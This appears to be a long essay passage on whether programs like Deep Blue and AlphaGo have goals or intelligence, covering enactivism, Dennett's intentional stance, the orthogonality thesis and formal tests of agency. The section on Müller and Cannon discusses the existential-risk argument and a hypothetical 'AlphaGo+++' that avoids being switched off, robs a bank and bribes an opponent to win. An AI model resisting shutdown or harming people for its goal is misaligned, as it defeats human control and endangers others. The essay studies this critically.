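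Dan Bruiger's *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* (2018) puts the same contrast in terms of tools and tool users. He argues that unless an AI is autopoietic, the values and priorities it shows are those of its programmers. He admits that neural networks complicate this, since nobody can fully specify what they will do, and he places them in an "ambiguous zone" between tool and agent. But he also says that an AI is autonomous to the extent that it is not pre-programmed, which is a different test. AlphaGo, which learned most of its judgement, is far more autonomous than Deep Blue by that test, but neither is autonomous at all by the test of autopoiesis. Engineers' inability to read AlphaGo's weights doesn't change this, because it doesn't give AlphaGo any needs.

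Bruiger's later essay *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (2021) compares the rewards used to train animals and machines. A food pellet works as a reward for a rat because the rat already needs food, and it works less well when the rat has just eaten. AlphaGo's reward of +1 met no need it had before training, so Bruiger would say that achieving the goal makes no difference to the machine.

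Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, accepts much of this argument. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) separate two questions: whether a system can judge how well it is doing, and where the standard for that judgement comes from. They analyse the main kinds of AI as follows.

| Kind of system | How it judges its own performance | Source of the standard |
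|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning, which imitates labelled examples | It does not | People, through the labels |
| Classical planning | By checking whether it has reached the goal | People, through the stated goal |
| Feedback control, as in a thermostat | By its distance from a target at each moment | People, through the target |
| Reinforcement learning | By where a whole course of action leads | People, through the reward |

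AlphaGo's first policy network belongs in the top row and its self-play in the bottom row, so it learned to judge its play by the results. The right-hand column is the same in every row. Some researchers have tried to change that with "intrinsic" rewards, which a program gets for things like improving its predictions of what will happen. Rafiee and Sutton consider this progress but say that full autonomy, with norms that arise from the system's own organisation, does not yet exist. They put language models in the top row because these models learn by imitating human text. This is too simple, since developers also train many of them by reinforcement learning, but moving them to the bottom row would not change where their standards come from.

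Rafiee and Sutton ask what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and suggest battery charge, intact hardware or learned competence as candidates, but they do not say what someone would have to build. They also ask whether a program with access to software tools could count as having a body, or only a robot could. Battery charge looks too easy, because a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger already keeps its battery charged, and if it fails it merely stops until someone plugs it in. Learned competence is more promising, because a network that goes on learning can lose old skills as it acquires new ones, and it might have to keep practising to remain the system it is. That would resemble the self-sustaining habits that Barandiaran and colleagues allow as a source of norms.

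Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reach the opposite conclusion by changing the definition. They draw on the 2009 conditions but take the one on norms to mean only that specific goals guide the system's behaviour. They find that systems built on large models meet all four of their own conditions, although users supply the initial goals. By this definition, Deep Blue also meets the condition on norms, since the goal of winning guided every move. They and Jaeger largely agree about where the goals come from, but disagree about whether a system whose goals come from others should be called agentic.

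### From having norms to being intelligent

Writers in this tradition differ over what requires self-maintenance. Barandiaran and colleagues say agency does, and *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran 2025) still describes agency as organised autonomy, found in everything from protocells to people. These are conditions for agency, so they don't settle how intelligent Deep Blue was. Enactivists who follow Varela say cognition, which they understand as making sense of a world in light of one's needs, requires self-maintenance. Jaeger says general intelligence requires self-maintenance, and Bruiger says intelligence itself does, or at least any intelligence that belongs to the machine and not to its makers.

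The step from agency to intelligence is the weakest in this view. Jaeger makes this step partly by definition, since he counts setting one's own goals among the requirements of general intelligence. Bruiger says that biological intelligence is the ability to survive, so that every living thing is intelligent. But by that definition, a thriving bacterium is as intelligent as a thriving chess champion, and we need another word for what the champion has more of.

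A better argument for the step concerns relevance. Any two things resemble each other in countless ways, and an intelligent system has to find the resemblances that matter. Rafiee and Sutton, following the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, say that what matters to an organism depends on its needs. The way a bacterium lives determines which chemicals are food, which are poison and which it can ignore. If nothing matters to a machine, it seems to have no basis for ignoring anything.

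AlphaGo is a counterexample to this argument. Its policy network learned to ignore nearly all the legal moves in a position, using a goal that DeepMind had given it. Filtering requires some standard of success, but it does not have to be the system's own. Perhaps a system facing an open-ended world needs its own standards because nobody can supply suitable ones for every situation. That is a claim about what engineering can achieve, so it cannot be settled by defining what a living thing is.

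Bruiger also discusses the comparison with flying. He says that birds and aeroplanes share more than aerodynamics, since both fly in order to get somewhere, and that this purpose comes from living creatures. He is right about the purpose, but the example weakens his argument. An aeroplane really flies even though its passengers chose the destination, so a chess machine might really be intelligent even though its goal came from IBM.

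Not everyone agrees that a bacterium has the right kind of self, either. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) seek a definition of agency that does not depend on being alive or conscious. They think an agent's actions must reflect what it has learned and done as an individual, along with its abilities and surroundings. A single cell regulates itself, but in their view it is not an agent, because its responses come from the kind of organism it is and hardly at all from its own history. They judged that the language models of the time were not agents either, but thought that adding a memory of past experience and the use of tools might help them become agents. Their account would therefore allow a machine to become an agent without ever maintaining itself, while excluding the enactive literature's best example of an agent.

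People also have goals that conflict with their own survival. A person on hunger strike refuses food for a cause, and few goals are more clearly a person's own. Jaeger treats most self-sacrifice in nature as serving relatives or offspring, and human suicide as a rare exception that takes great effort. But food is still good for the hunger striker's body, by the same norm that makes sugar good for a bacterium, and she has decided that something else matters more.

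## The view that an intelligent being sets its own ends

A person on hunger strike has weighed one thing she wants against another and decided which is worth pursuing. Some philosophers think this ability to choose goals, and not only find ways to reach them, separates a mind from a tool. On their view, Deep Blue and AlphaGo are not intelligent because neither decides what to aim for. A machine that kept itself alive would not be intelligent either if it couldn't choose its own goals.

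### Four abilities that people call having a goal

People say something "has a goal" when it can do any of four different things. A thermostat pursues a given goal when it turns on the heating in a cold room. A route planner also chooses means and subgoals, such as getting to a bridge in order to cross a river. A toddler generates a new goal and learns from it when she can stack three blocks and tries a fourth without being asked. Value-setting is judging a final goal and revising it for a reason, as someone does when she gives up a career because she has come to think it is pointless.

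Deep Blue and AlphaGo could both pursue the goal of winning and choose means to it. AlphaGo's goal stayed the same in every game of self-play, although self-play may look like goal generation because the network faced stronger opponents as it improved.

Some later programs do generate goals. In a 2022 survey, Cédric Colas and colleagues call them "autotelic" agents, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". A goal in their sense has two parts: a description, such as "red block on blue block", and a function that scores how far the agent has achieved it. The agent picks a description, tries to make it true, scores the attempt and learns from the score, so nobody has to set each task. Many of these programs choose what to practise by their learning progress:

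learning progress = | recent success rate − earlier success rate |

Suppose a robot's success rate has risen from 95% to 96% at stacking two blocks and from 20% to 35% at stacking three, and has stayed at 0% for ten. Its learning progress is 1, 15 and 0 percentage points, so it practises stacking three blocks. Because the formula ignores the sign of the change, the robot also goes back to a skill it is losing.

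Language models have widened the range of goals such programs can set. In Voyager, a system that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023, the language model GPT-4 proposes tasks for a player in the video game Minecraft, based on what the player is carrying and what is nearby. In MAGELLAN (2025), Loris Gaven and colleagues had a language-model agent learn to predict its own learning progress, even on goals it had not practised. Both programs take on tasks that nobody picked individually, but neither evaluates the standard that makes a task worth trying. Their makers chose that standard, which is learning progress in MAGELLAN and the discovery of as many different things as possible in Voyager.

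A human Go player can ask whether winning is worth pursuing. Lee Sedol retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player in the world, there was now an entity that nobody could defeat. He could still beat other people, but doing so no longer seemed worth as much to him. AlphaGo had stopped playing two years earlier because DeepMind decided to retire it.

### The two meanings of "value"

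The word "value" can obscure this difference, because AlphaGo has a "value network" and Lee made a value judgement. The network's "value" is only its forecast of the result. A program that is trying to win will head for a position with a high forecast, one that is trying to lose will avoid it, and a bookmaker will use the number to set odds. The same forecast can serve all three purposes, so it doesn't determine whether the result is good.

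The network has no way to assess whether winning is worthwhile, because it receives the results of games as data. If DeepMind had swapped the labels for wins and losses, the same training procedure would have taught the network to predict losses, and nothing in the procedure could have detected the error. The term "utility function", a common name for whatever an agent maximises, can mislead in the same way, since an agent can have one without judging that anything is useful.

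None of this is a defect in the value network, since a grandmaster who says that White is better is usually making a forecast too. But she can also ask whether she wants to spend the evening playing chess, and she can't answer that by forecasting the result.

### Haugeland and Smith on caring

In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". One of his examples is a story about a woman whose frightened pet rat ran up inside her jeans on a university campus, so she had to take them down in public to get it out. Haugeland thinks that we find this funny because we can imagine her embarrassment, and that only someone who cares about who they are can be embarrassed. He concludes that a machine without this concern could not understand the story.

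Haugeland's claim is about understanding, and it is hard to test. Language models can explain why a story like this is funny, so giving the explanation evidently doesn't require a self-image to protect. Haugeland could reply, much as Searle would, that the model still doesn't get the joke, but then his argument doesn't predict what machines will be able to do.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, develops Haugeland's idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do well "reckoning" and contrasts it with judgement, which is careful thought by someone committed to getting the world right and acting responsibly in it. A system with judgement must know that its representations are about something beyond them and care whether they are correct. AlphaGo doesn't meet this standard. If the programmer who placed its stones had put one on the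 wrong point, AlphaGo would have kept playing from the position in its memory. A camera would let it detect the mistake, but Smith would say that checking a record against an image is still reckoning unless the difference matters to the machine.

Dumouchel (2019) argues in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* that judgement begins where rules can't settle what to do. To apply a rule, someone has to decide whether it fits the case. A second rule could settle that, but then someone has to decide whether the second rule fits, so at some point a person has to judge without a rule. Dumouchel thinks that present machines can't do this, partly because they have no stake in the results. He doesn't regard this as a permanent limit. People could perhaps build machines that have concerns of their own and refuse orders, but he says they don't because they want "mechanical slaves".

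However, a being can care about an outcome without having chosen it as an end. A dog cares about its dinner, and dinner is surely the dog's own goal, but the dog has never considered whether dinner is worth wanting. If Haugeland is right, a machine needs to care about things, as the dog already does. Those who also require an intelligent being to set its own ends need a separate argument for that.

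### Totschnig on full autonomy

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig distinguishes two senses of autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it finds its own way through traffic, although people have decided what it is for. Since Kant, philosophers have used the word for a stronger capacity, to "give oneself the law" by deciding what one's goal or principle will be. Totschnig calls this full autonomy and argues that a machine could have it.

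He argues against what he calls the finality argument, which holds that a rational agent will never change its final goal because it judges every possible action by the goal it has now. For example, an agent whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible would decide against caring about ecosystems instead, because it would then make fewer paper clips.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts this argument with some exceptions. For instance, an agent might change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives a more dramatic case, in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy the paper-clip maker and all the paper clips it can find unless the paper-clip maker changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. If it agrees, the stronger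 AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paper clips. The paper-clip maker agrees to change its final goal because doing so leads to more paper clips.

Totschnig replies that an agent's goals are not separate from its beliefs. An agent that set out to turn the universe into paper clips would eventually have to ask whether a bent wire is still a paper clip when there is no paper left. A more precise definition wouldn't remove the problem, because every definition depends on some theory of the world. An instruction to collect phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, would puzzle anyone who knew that it doesn't exist. So an agent that learns enough may end up doing something its makers never intended.

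That is a good reason to doubt that people can control a very capable machine by wording its goal carefully. But Totschnig also counts such reinterpretation as full autonomy for all practical purposes. This seems too generous, because an employee can work out what an unclear instruction means without deciding what to do with her life.

Totschnig's other, more ambitious argument is that a machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has force only if some value supports it, and it would drop a goal that had no such support. Totschnig calls this argument incontrovertible, but people often keep goals they can't justify. A woman may know that nothing further supports her love of chess and go on playing just as happily. To show that a machine would be different, he would have to show that any intelligent being that notices its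 goal lacks a justification will look for another.

Defenders of the finality argument accuse their critics of imagining future machines as people, while Totschnig accuses the defenders of imagining them as today's programs. In an Ethics Blog post about Totschnig's article, Segerdahl (2022) suspects that both sides are looking for the right human self-image to project onto AI, and doubts that this is a sensible aim.

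*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis 2020) makes a more practical objection to the finality argument. The argument assumes an agent that predicts the effects of its actions perfectly, and no such agent can exist. A real agent might change its goal by mistake, or because it uses a shortcut instead of working out the best action. This is correct, but it doesn't help show that machines can set their own values. A brain injury can also change what a person wants, but that change isn't autonomous.

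### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon put the ability to judge goals to a different use. In Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the target is a well-known argument that AI could destroy humanity:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
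- So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. For example, if Deep Blue's scores for chess positions were reversed, it would search just as well for a way to lose.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think they concern different kinds of intelligence. The claim about superintelligence is about general intelligence, which is like ours but greater, while the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which only serves existing goals. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Likewise, an adult playing chess with a small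 child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. If general intelligence includes this ability to step back, it should also include the ability to ask whether a final goal is any good, in which case the two premises don't combine into a valid argument.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary "AlphaGo+++". According to those who fear such a machine, it could realise that it can't win at Go if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. But it apparently couldn't realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it should keep its promises. Müller and Cannon say this limit on what it can realise looks arbitrary.

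Häggström answers that the machine could consider all of these thoughts, and that the question is which of them it would accept. Intelligence also involves rejecting what is false, so a more intelligent machine is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. He argues that for a machine that cares only about Go, "better" means "leads to more wins", so the claim that keeping a promise is better, other things being equal, is false.

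This goes too far, because a superintelligent machine would surely know what people mean by "better". Häggström's reply is stronger when he gives such words a meaning independent of the machine's goal. The machine could then agree that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, and ask why that should matter to it. The line between the thought about being switched off and the thought about promises therefore isn't arbitrary. The first affects what the machine does because it bears on winning. The machine can understand the second, and even believe it, without acting on it.

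Häggström admits that he could be wrong if three disputed claims in moral philosophy were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that whoever knows them must act on them. *The Domain of Orthogonality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar objection to Bostrom, arguing that if moral truths were motivating by themselves, many combinations of intelligence and goals would be impossible. Bostrom replies that an agent could be excellent at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp such truths. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except on future Tuesdays, and would accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid slight discomfort on any other day. This preference may be irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at arranging for his pains to fall on Tuesdays.

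The orthogonality thesis holds up largely because Bostrom defines intelligence so that it doesn't include judging ends. He has good reason to, since he wants to predict what powerful systems would do, and planning ability matters for that whether or not the system is wise. But the thesis is only about what is possible, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, objects that arguments about AI risk rely on a stronger claim.

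Neither side has shown that Deep Blue and AlphaGo lack intelligence. Müller and Cannon themselves call AlphaGo superintelligent in the instrumental sense. People who never question their goals can also be very clever. Häggström compares the paper-clip-making AI to a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. Such an addict may plan the theft with great skill.

### Hume's objection and the regress

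An older reason to doubt that intelligence could supply final ends comes from the philosopher David Hume, who held that reason tells us how to get what we want but can't by itself make us want anything. If you ask a man why he exercises, Hume wrote, he will say that he wants to stay healthy. If you ask why he wants that, he will say that sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he can't give a reason. On this view, AlphaGo is no worse off than we are, because reasoning didn't produce our final goals either.

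A follower of Hume can explain the apparent counterexample of the adult who lets the child win. If a win is worth 1 to the adult and the child's delight is worth 2, he gains more by losing, so he loses on purpose. He has not revised a final goal, just as Deep Blue did not revise one when it sacrificed a pawn. A machine with the same two goals and the same weights would also lose on purpose.

Häggström argues similarly when the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asks why the paper-clip maker couldn't see that ecosystems are more valuable and switch goals. Häggström answers that if it did switch, paper clips had never been its final goal. Its goal must have been to make paper clips until something worthier came along. But if every change of goal proves that the old goal wasn't final, it is true by definition that final goals don't change, and nothing follows about how real agents behave. Häggström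 concedes that this reasoning is somewhat circular.

Even someone who rejects Hume's view faces a regress. To judge a goal, a person needs a standard. If she chose that standard, she used an earlier one to choose it, and since her life had a beginning, she must have started with standards she did not choose. Dennis describes the same structure in a machine whose higher-level functions pick its lower-level goals. The machine could stop making paper clips once the world had enough of them and turn to something more useful, but its highest-level function would stay as its makers wrote it.

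Müller discusses a possible answer to the regress in *Philosophy of AI* (2025). The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. Someone who enjoys meatballs, for example, may wish he didn't. Frankfurt thought that being able to overrule our preferences in this way is part of being a person. This ability is important, but it doesn't stop the regress, because the wish not to enjoy meatballs also came from somewhere.

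If setting one's own values means having chosen all of them, nobody does it, and the criterion excludes Kasparov as well as Deep Blue. A more modest version requires only that a being can revise its values. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared knowledge to a ship that sailors must rebuild at sea, replacing one plank while they stand on the others. People can revise any of their values in the same way, though not all at once. A woman brought up to value both loyalty and honesty, without choosing either, may decide that loyalty matters less after a friend asks her to lie, and years later she may reconsider honesty too.

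AlphaGo cannot set its own ends, partly because it has only one final goal. Müller and Cannon observe that we often reflect on our goals when they conflict. A machine whose only goal is to win has nothing to weigh against winning. Giving it a second goal with a fixed weight would not be enough, since it would then pursue the weighted sum as rigidly as it now pursues the win. It would also have to be able to revise the weights in light of what it had learned and whatever else it valued.

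### Evolution and the programmers

Human beings did not choose their first desires, which came from evolution, and AlphaGo did not choose its goal, which came from DeepMind. It may therefore seem unfair to count the origin of AlphaGo's goal against its intelligence. Bruiger thinks the two cases differ, because a program's values come from its programmers, while an organism has its values only because creatures with other values died out.

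Whether a goal is a being's own can't depend on whether someone gave it that goal on purpose, so it doesn't matter that programmers have purposes and evolution has none. Suppose engineers who wanted a chess champion built an exact living copy of Kasparov. The copy's love of chess would fulfil their purpose, yet it would seem as much his own as the original Kasparov's. If Deep Blue had instead come together by accident in a scrapyard, nobody would have given it the aim of winning, but it would care no more about winning than the machine IBM built.

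A better contrast is in what each process passed on. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it mostly gave them desires for other things, such as food, sex and company. These desires conflict, and people use contraception to satisfy one of them without leaving more descendants. AlphaGo's training rewarded winning, and winning is also the result AlphaGo searches for. Evolution therefore gave people conflicting desires to reflect on, which DeepMind had no reason to build into AlphaGo.

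It also matters who can change the goal afterwards. Dumouchel compares a tiger with a robotic lawnmower. Both adapt to their surroundings, but for the tiger adapting means surviving and reproducing, while the lawnmower's makers decided that for it adapting means cutting grass and returning to its charger. The makers could later give the lawnmower a different goal, whereas evolution can't change the goal of a grown tiger.

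Parents are more like programmers than evolution is, because they intend their children to have certain values. A child may take up chess only because her father wanted a champion. At twenty she may give it up, or she may think it over and keep playing because she has found that she loves the game. Either way, she has made her own decision, even though the ambition was originally her father's. AlphaGo would stop trying to win only if someone at DeepMind changed the program.

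## The view that goals are read from behaviour

Even people who deny that AlphaGo cares about winning find it natural to say that it tries to win. Some philosophers and AI researchers see nothing wrong with this, because they think a system has a goal if treating it as having one is a good way to explain and predict what it does, whether or not it is alive or ever questions its goals. Dennett developed the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971), with a chess computer as his example, 26 years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

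### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett describes three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting a chess computer's next move. If you take the physical stance, you start from the machine's physical state and use the laws of nature to trace the electricity through its circuits and work out the move. This would work in principle but would take an absurd amount of work. In practice, people mostly use the physical stance to predict breakdowns, as when they expect a computer not to respond because it isn't plugged in.

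If you take the design stance, you ignore the physics and rely on what each part is for. Someone who has the program can work out the machine's reply by following the instructions by hand, as long as nothing breaks.

By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict in this way. An opponent could still take the intentional stance. He assumes that the computer has certain goals, such as checkmate and winning pieces, and certain information, such as where the pieces stand. Then he works out the most rational move given those goals and that information. If he leaves his queen undefended, he can expect to lose it without knowing any of the program's code. Dennett calls anything that people can explain and predict by taking this stance an intentional system.

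The intentional stance is convenient but risky. A prediction from the design stance fails if a part breaks, while one from the intentional stance also fails if every part works but the design is poor. In 1997, for example, Kasparov looked for a deep reason behind a Deep Blue move that apparently came from a bug. Only someone who examined the program could have explained that move.

Dennett calls doubts about whether the computer really has beliefs and desires "misplaced", because his definition requires only that people can predict the computer by ascribing them to it. Someone who prefers to talk about stored information and goal specifications will make the same predictions. The choice of stance is practical, so one person can take the intentional stance to play against the machine, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it. Dennett adds that a player can also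 refuse to take the intentional stance and accept being checkmated.

Dennett did not think the chess computer was much like a person. He called its rationality "pinched and artificial" because it only played chess. In a later essay, quoted in Boing Boing's *Daniel Dennett on chess, Kasparov, and Deep Blue* (2007), he wrote that computers don't know when to accept a draw, and that existing ones can't be bored, embarrassed or anxious about losing.

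### A goal that no line of code states

The designer of a chess program once complained to Dennett that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful, because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Dennett reports that the program contained nothing like "get the queen out early". The habit emerged from how its processes worked together.

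For example, a chess program's evaluation function might add a tenth of a pawn for every square the queen can reach. After both sides have moved their king's pawns forward two squares, White's queen could reach four squares from where it starts. From h5, on the right-hand edge of the board, it could reach thirteen. Moving the queen there at once would therefore raise the program's evaluation by nine-tenths of a pawn, although its programmer only wrote a rule about mobility and may never have considered when the queen should move.

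If goals are read from behaviour, failing to find a goal in a program's code doesn't show that the program lacks it. AlphaGo's designers, for example, wrote down the aim of winning but none of the smaller aims that its play seems to serve.

The same example also shows how reading goals from behaviour can mislead. The invented program's goal could be to get its queen out or to gain mobility, and in most openings it would make the same moves either way. To tell which goal it has, we would need positions in which the queen has more mobility on its home square, and there the program would leave it where it was. The complaint about the rival program was a good guide to its usual games, but might have failed in unusual ones.

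### Predicting the result without the moves

The intentional stance is useful even to someone who can't work out the best move. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) asks what it means for him to believe that Kasparov is a better player than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to predict different moves for the two, so in any position he would expect either of them to play the best move he could find himself. But he does expect a game between them to end in one of the vast number of positions that count as a win for Kasparov, and that expectation could turn out to be wrong.

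His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he confidently predicts where the car will end up, and would do so even if they had started from another part of the city. He only needs to know that his friend wants to get him to the airport, plans well enough and knows the roads. Similarly, people who bet on AlphaGo to win its second game against Lee were right about the result, though hardly any of them could have predicted its 37th move.

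A reader commented under Yudkowsky's post that we also know where a pinball will end up, and nobody thinks gravity is intelligent. Another replied that gravity never sends water up a small slope to reach a bigger drop on the other side. If the road to the airport is closed, the friend will drive away from the airport for a while to get round the closure, and a chess program will give up a piece to win the game later, but a ball that meets a barrier just stops. The better sign of a goal is therefore that a system finds another route to the same result when something gets in its way.

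A third reader pointed out that a thermostat shows this sign too. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. So either thermostats have goals, or having a goal takes more than showing this sign.

### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

Two research groups have tried to make the idea precise enough to calculate. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of the same behaviour. In the mechanical one, the system is a device that responds to each input according to some rule. In the other, it is an agent that acts to achieve some goal. They treat the two explanations as equally likely at the start and then apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Because the starting probabilities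 are equal, they cancel out:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [ P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device) ]

Suppose an agent would behave in the observed way with probability 0.02 and a device with probability 0.001. If the system was equally likely to be either before its behaviour was observed, the probability that it is an agent is now 0.02/0.021, or about 95%. The probabilities of the behaviour are small because any exact sequence of actions is unlikely in advance, but only their ratio, 20 to 1, affects the result.

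Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moved around a small maze with four coloured balloons. The device explanation was that the triangle followed a rule that chose its next step from its last step and the contents of the cell ahead, while the agent explanation was that it wanted one of the balloons and usually took the best step towards it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one in favour of the device explanation. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were more than 900 to one in favour of the agent explanation. The agent explanation was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because a triangle following a simple rule would have been very unlikely to reach it.

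In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device explanation was far better when the researchers considered only agents that stick to one goal, but the agent explanation was far better once they included agents that occasionally switch goals. The triangle's path was the same in both calculations, so the result depended on which kinds of agent the observer considered. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability.

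They also apply the idea informally to three of Dennett's examples. "It wants to reach the ground" is a poor explanation of a falling stone because it doesn't account for the stone's curved path. A thermostat is on the borderline, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. The case for the intentional stance is strong for AlphaGo's policy network, even when it plays without search, because a mechanical description would be a huge list of arbitrary-looking weights, while the goal of winning at Go takes only a few words to state.

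However, that comparison makes the goal explanation look simpler than it is. The few words predict the network's moves only for someone who can already find good moves in Go, which takes years of study or another huge list of weights. Orseau and colleagues notice a version of this problem. If computing time counts against the device explanation but planning doesn't count against the agent explanation, everything may look like an agent. They suggest penalising the agent explanation to compensate.

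### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves perfectly for stopping the water, but it would not have been any bigger if the pipe had been wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, by contrast, would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

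Their simplest example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips to the wrong side 75% of the time. The two chances are reversed, and a mouse that wants the cheese should choose left. An experimenter can let the mouse learn about the new ice over many trials and then see whether it changes its choice. A mouse that keeps going right has a habit of going right, but it isn't going right in order to get the cheese.

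The test gives different results for AlphaGo in training and for the finished program. If captured stones changed colour instead of leaving the board, moves that had led to wins would start to lead to losses. In training, the program would learn to play differently, so by this test the training process is an agent. The trained networks, with their weights fixed, would recommend the same moves as before in every position. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a trained policy is generally not an agent, although the process that produced it is.

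The complete AlphaGo program falls somewhere in between, because it also searches. If engineers updated the rules in its code, the search would work out the new positions correctly, and the rollouts, which supply half of each evaluation, would identify the winner correctly. The networks would still judge positions by the standards of ordinary Go. Deep Blue would also adapt partially if someone rebuilt its chips to follow new rules. But it is debatable whether changing a machine's rules informs it of a change, as one might inform a person, or turns it into a different machine. The test can't be applied without settling this, because a system can adapt only to a change it can register.

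*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a related difficulty. Kenton and colleagues divide the variables in their models into ordinary ones, such as where the mouse is, and "mechanisms", such as how slippery the ice is, but they don't define what makes something a mechanism. Essentially the same situation can be drawn with or without mechanisms, and their procedure finds an agent in one drawing and none in the other. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* also objects that the procedure is theoretical and can't be applied in practice. These are faults in the formal method. The underlying question, whether a system would have acted differently if its actions had had different effects, remains a good one, and *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on it.

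### Goals that come from learning by results

The philosopher Patrick Butlin looks for goals in a system's past. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he argues that reinforcement learning can give a program goals, but training on labelled examples cannot. His example of a program trained on labelled examples is AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, AlexNet labels a picture, receives the correct label and adjusts its weights. Its answer does not affect which picture comes next. Butlin says that AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, but pursues no goal.

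A program that learns by reinforcement receives a reward instead of the correct answer, and its actions affect the situation it faces next. To do well, it has to learn which actions are worth taking for what they lead to. DQN, the program that learned to play Breakout, does this by adjusting its estimate of an action's worth in the direction of

R + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the program's current estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose an action earns nothing at once but leads to a situation worth 0.8. If γ is 0.9 and the old estimate was 0.3, then R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) is 0 + 0.72 − 0.3 = 0.42, so the program raises its estimate. Over many games, credit for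 a reward passes back to the earlier actions that made it possible.

Butlin calls behaviour instrumental when a system produces it because it contributes to later success. His definition of an agent combines this with learning. An agent has learned to respond selectively to its situation, through a process that is sensitive to how its actions change what happens next and that tends to improve its results over a whole episode, such as a game. The process doesn't have to track which situation each action leads to, so he also counts a method that only records how much reward followed each action and favours the actions with the best averages.

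AlphaGo's self-play worked much like this, since it made moves more likely if the games containing them tended to end in wins. On Butlin's account, winning can therefore be a program's own goal, because the goal belongs to the program as a whole and the program's own past results explain why it plays as it does. It is the program's own only in a modest sense, since DeepMind chose the reward. Butlin also says he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

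The program that played Lee is a less straightforward case, because the network that proposed its moves had only learned to imitate human players. Butlin denies that such an imitator is an agent, even if it behaves exactly like a program that learned from rewards. Its moves may be good for winning, but it was trained only to match the moves in its examples. He calls the claim that it plays them in order to win "merely an interpretative gloss". AlphaGo's value network, however, had learned from self-play which positions lead to wins, and its search used those forecasts to choose moves. This is probably enough to meet Butlin's definition. AlphaGo Zero, which learned everything from its own games, meets it easily.

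Butlin disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about trained programs that have stopped learning. Kenton and colleagues ask what the program would do if its actions had different effects, and a fixed network would do the same as before. Butlin asks why the program acts as it does now, and the answer is still that such actions led to reward in training. Both are right about the facts. Kenton's test is useful for predicting how a finished program would cope with a change, while Butlin's explains where its present behaviour came from.

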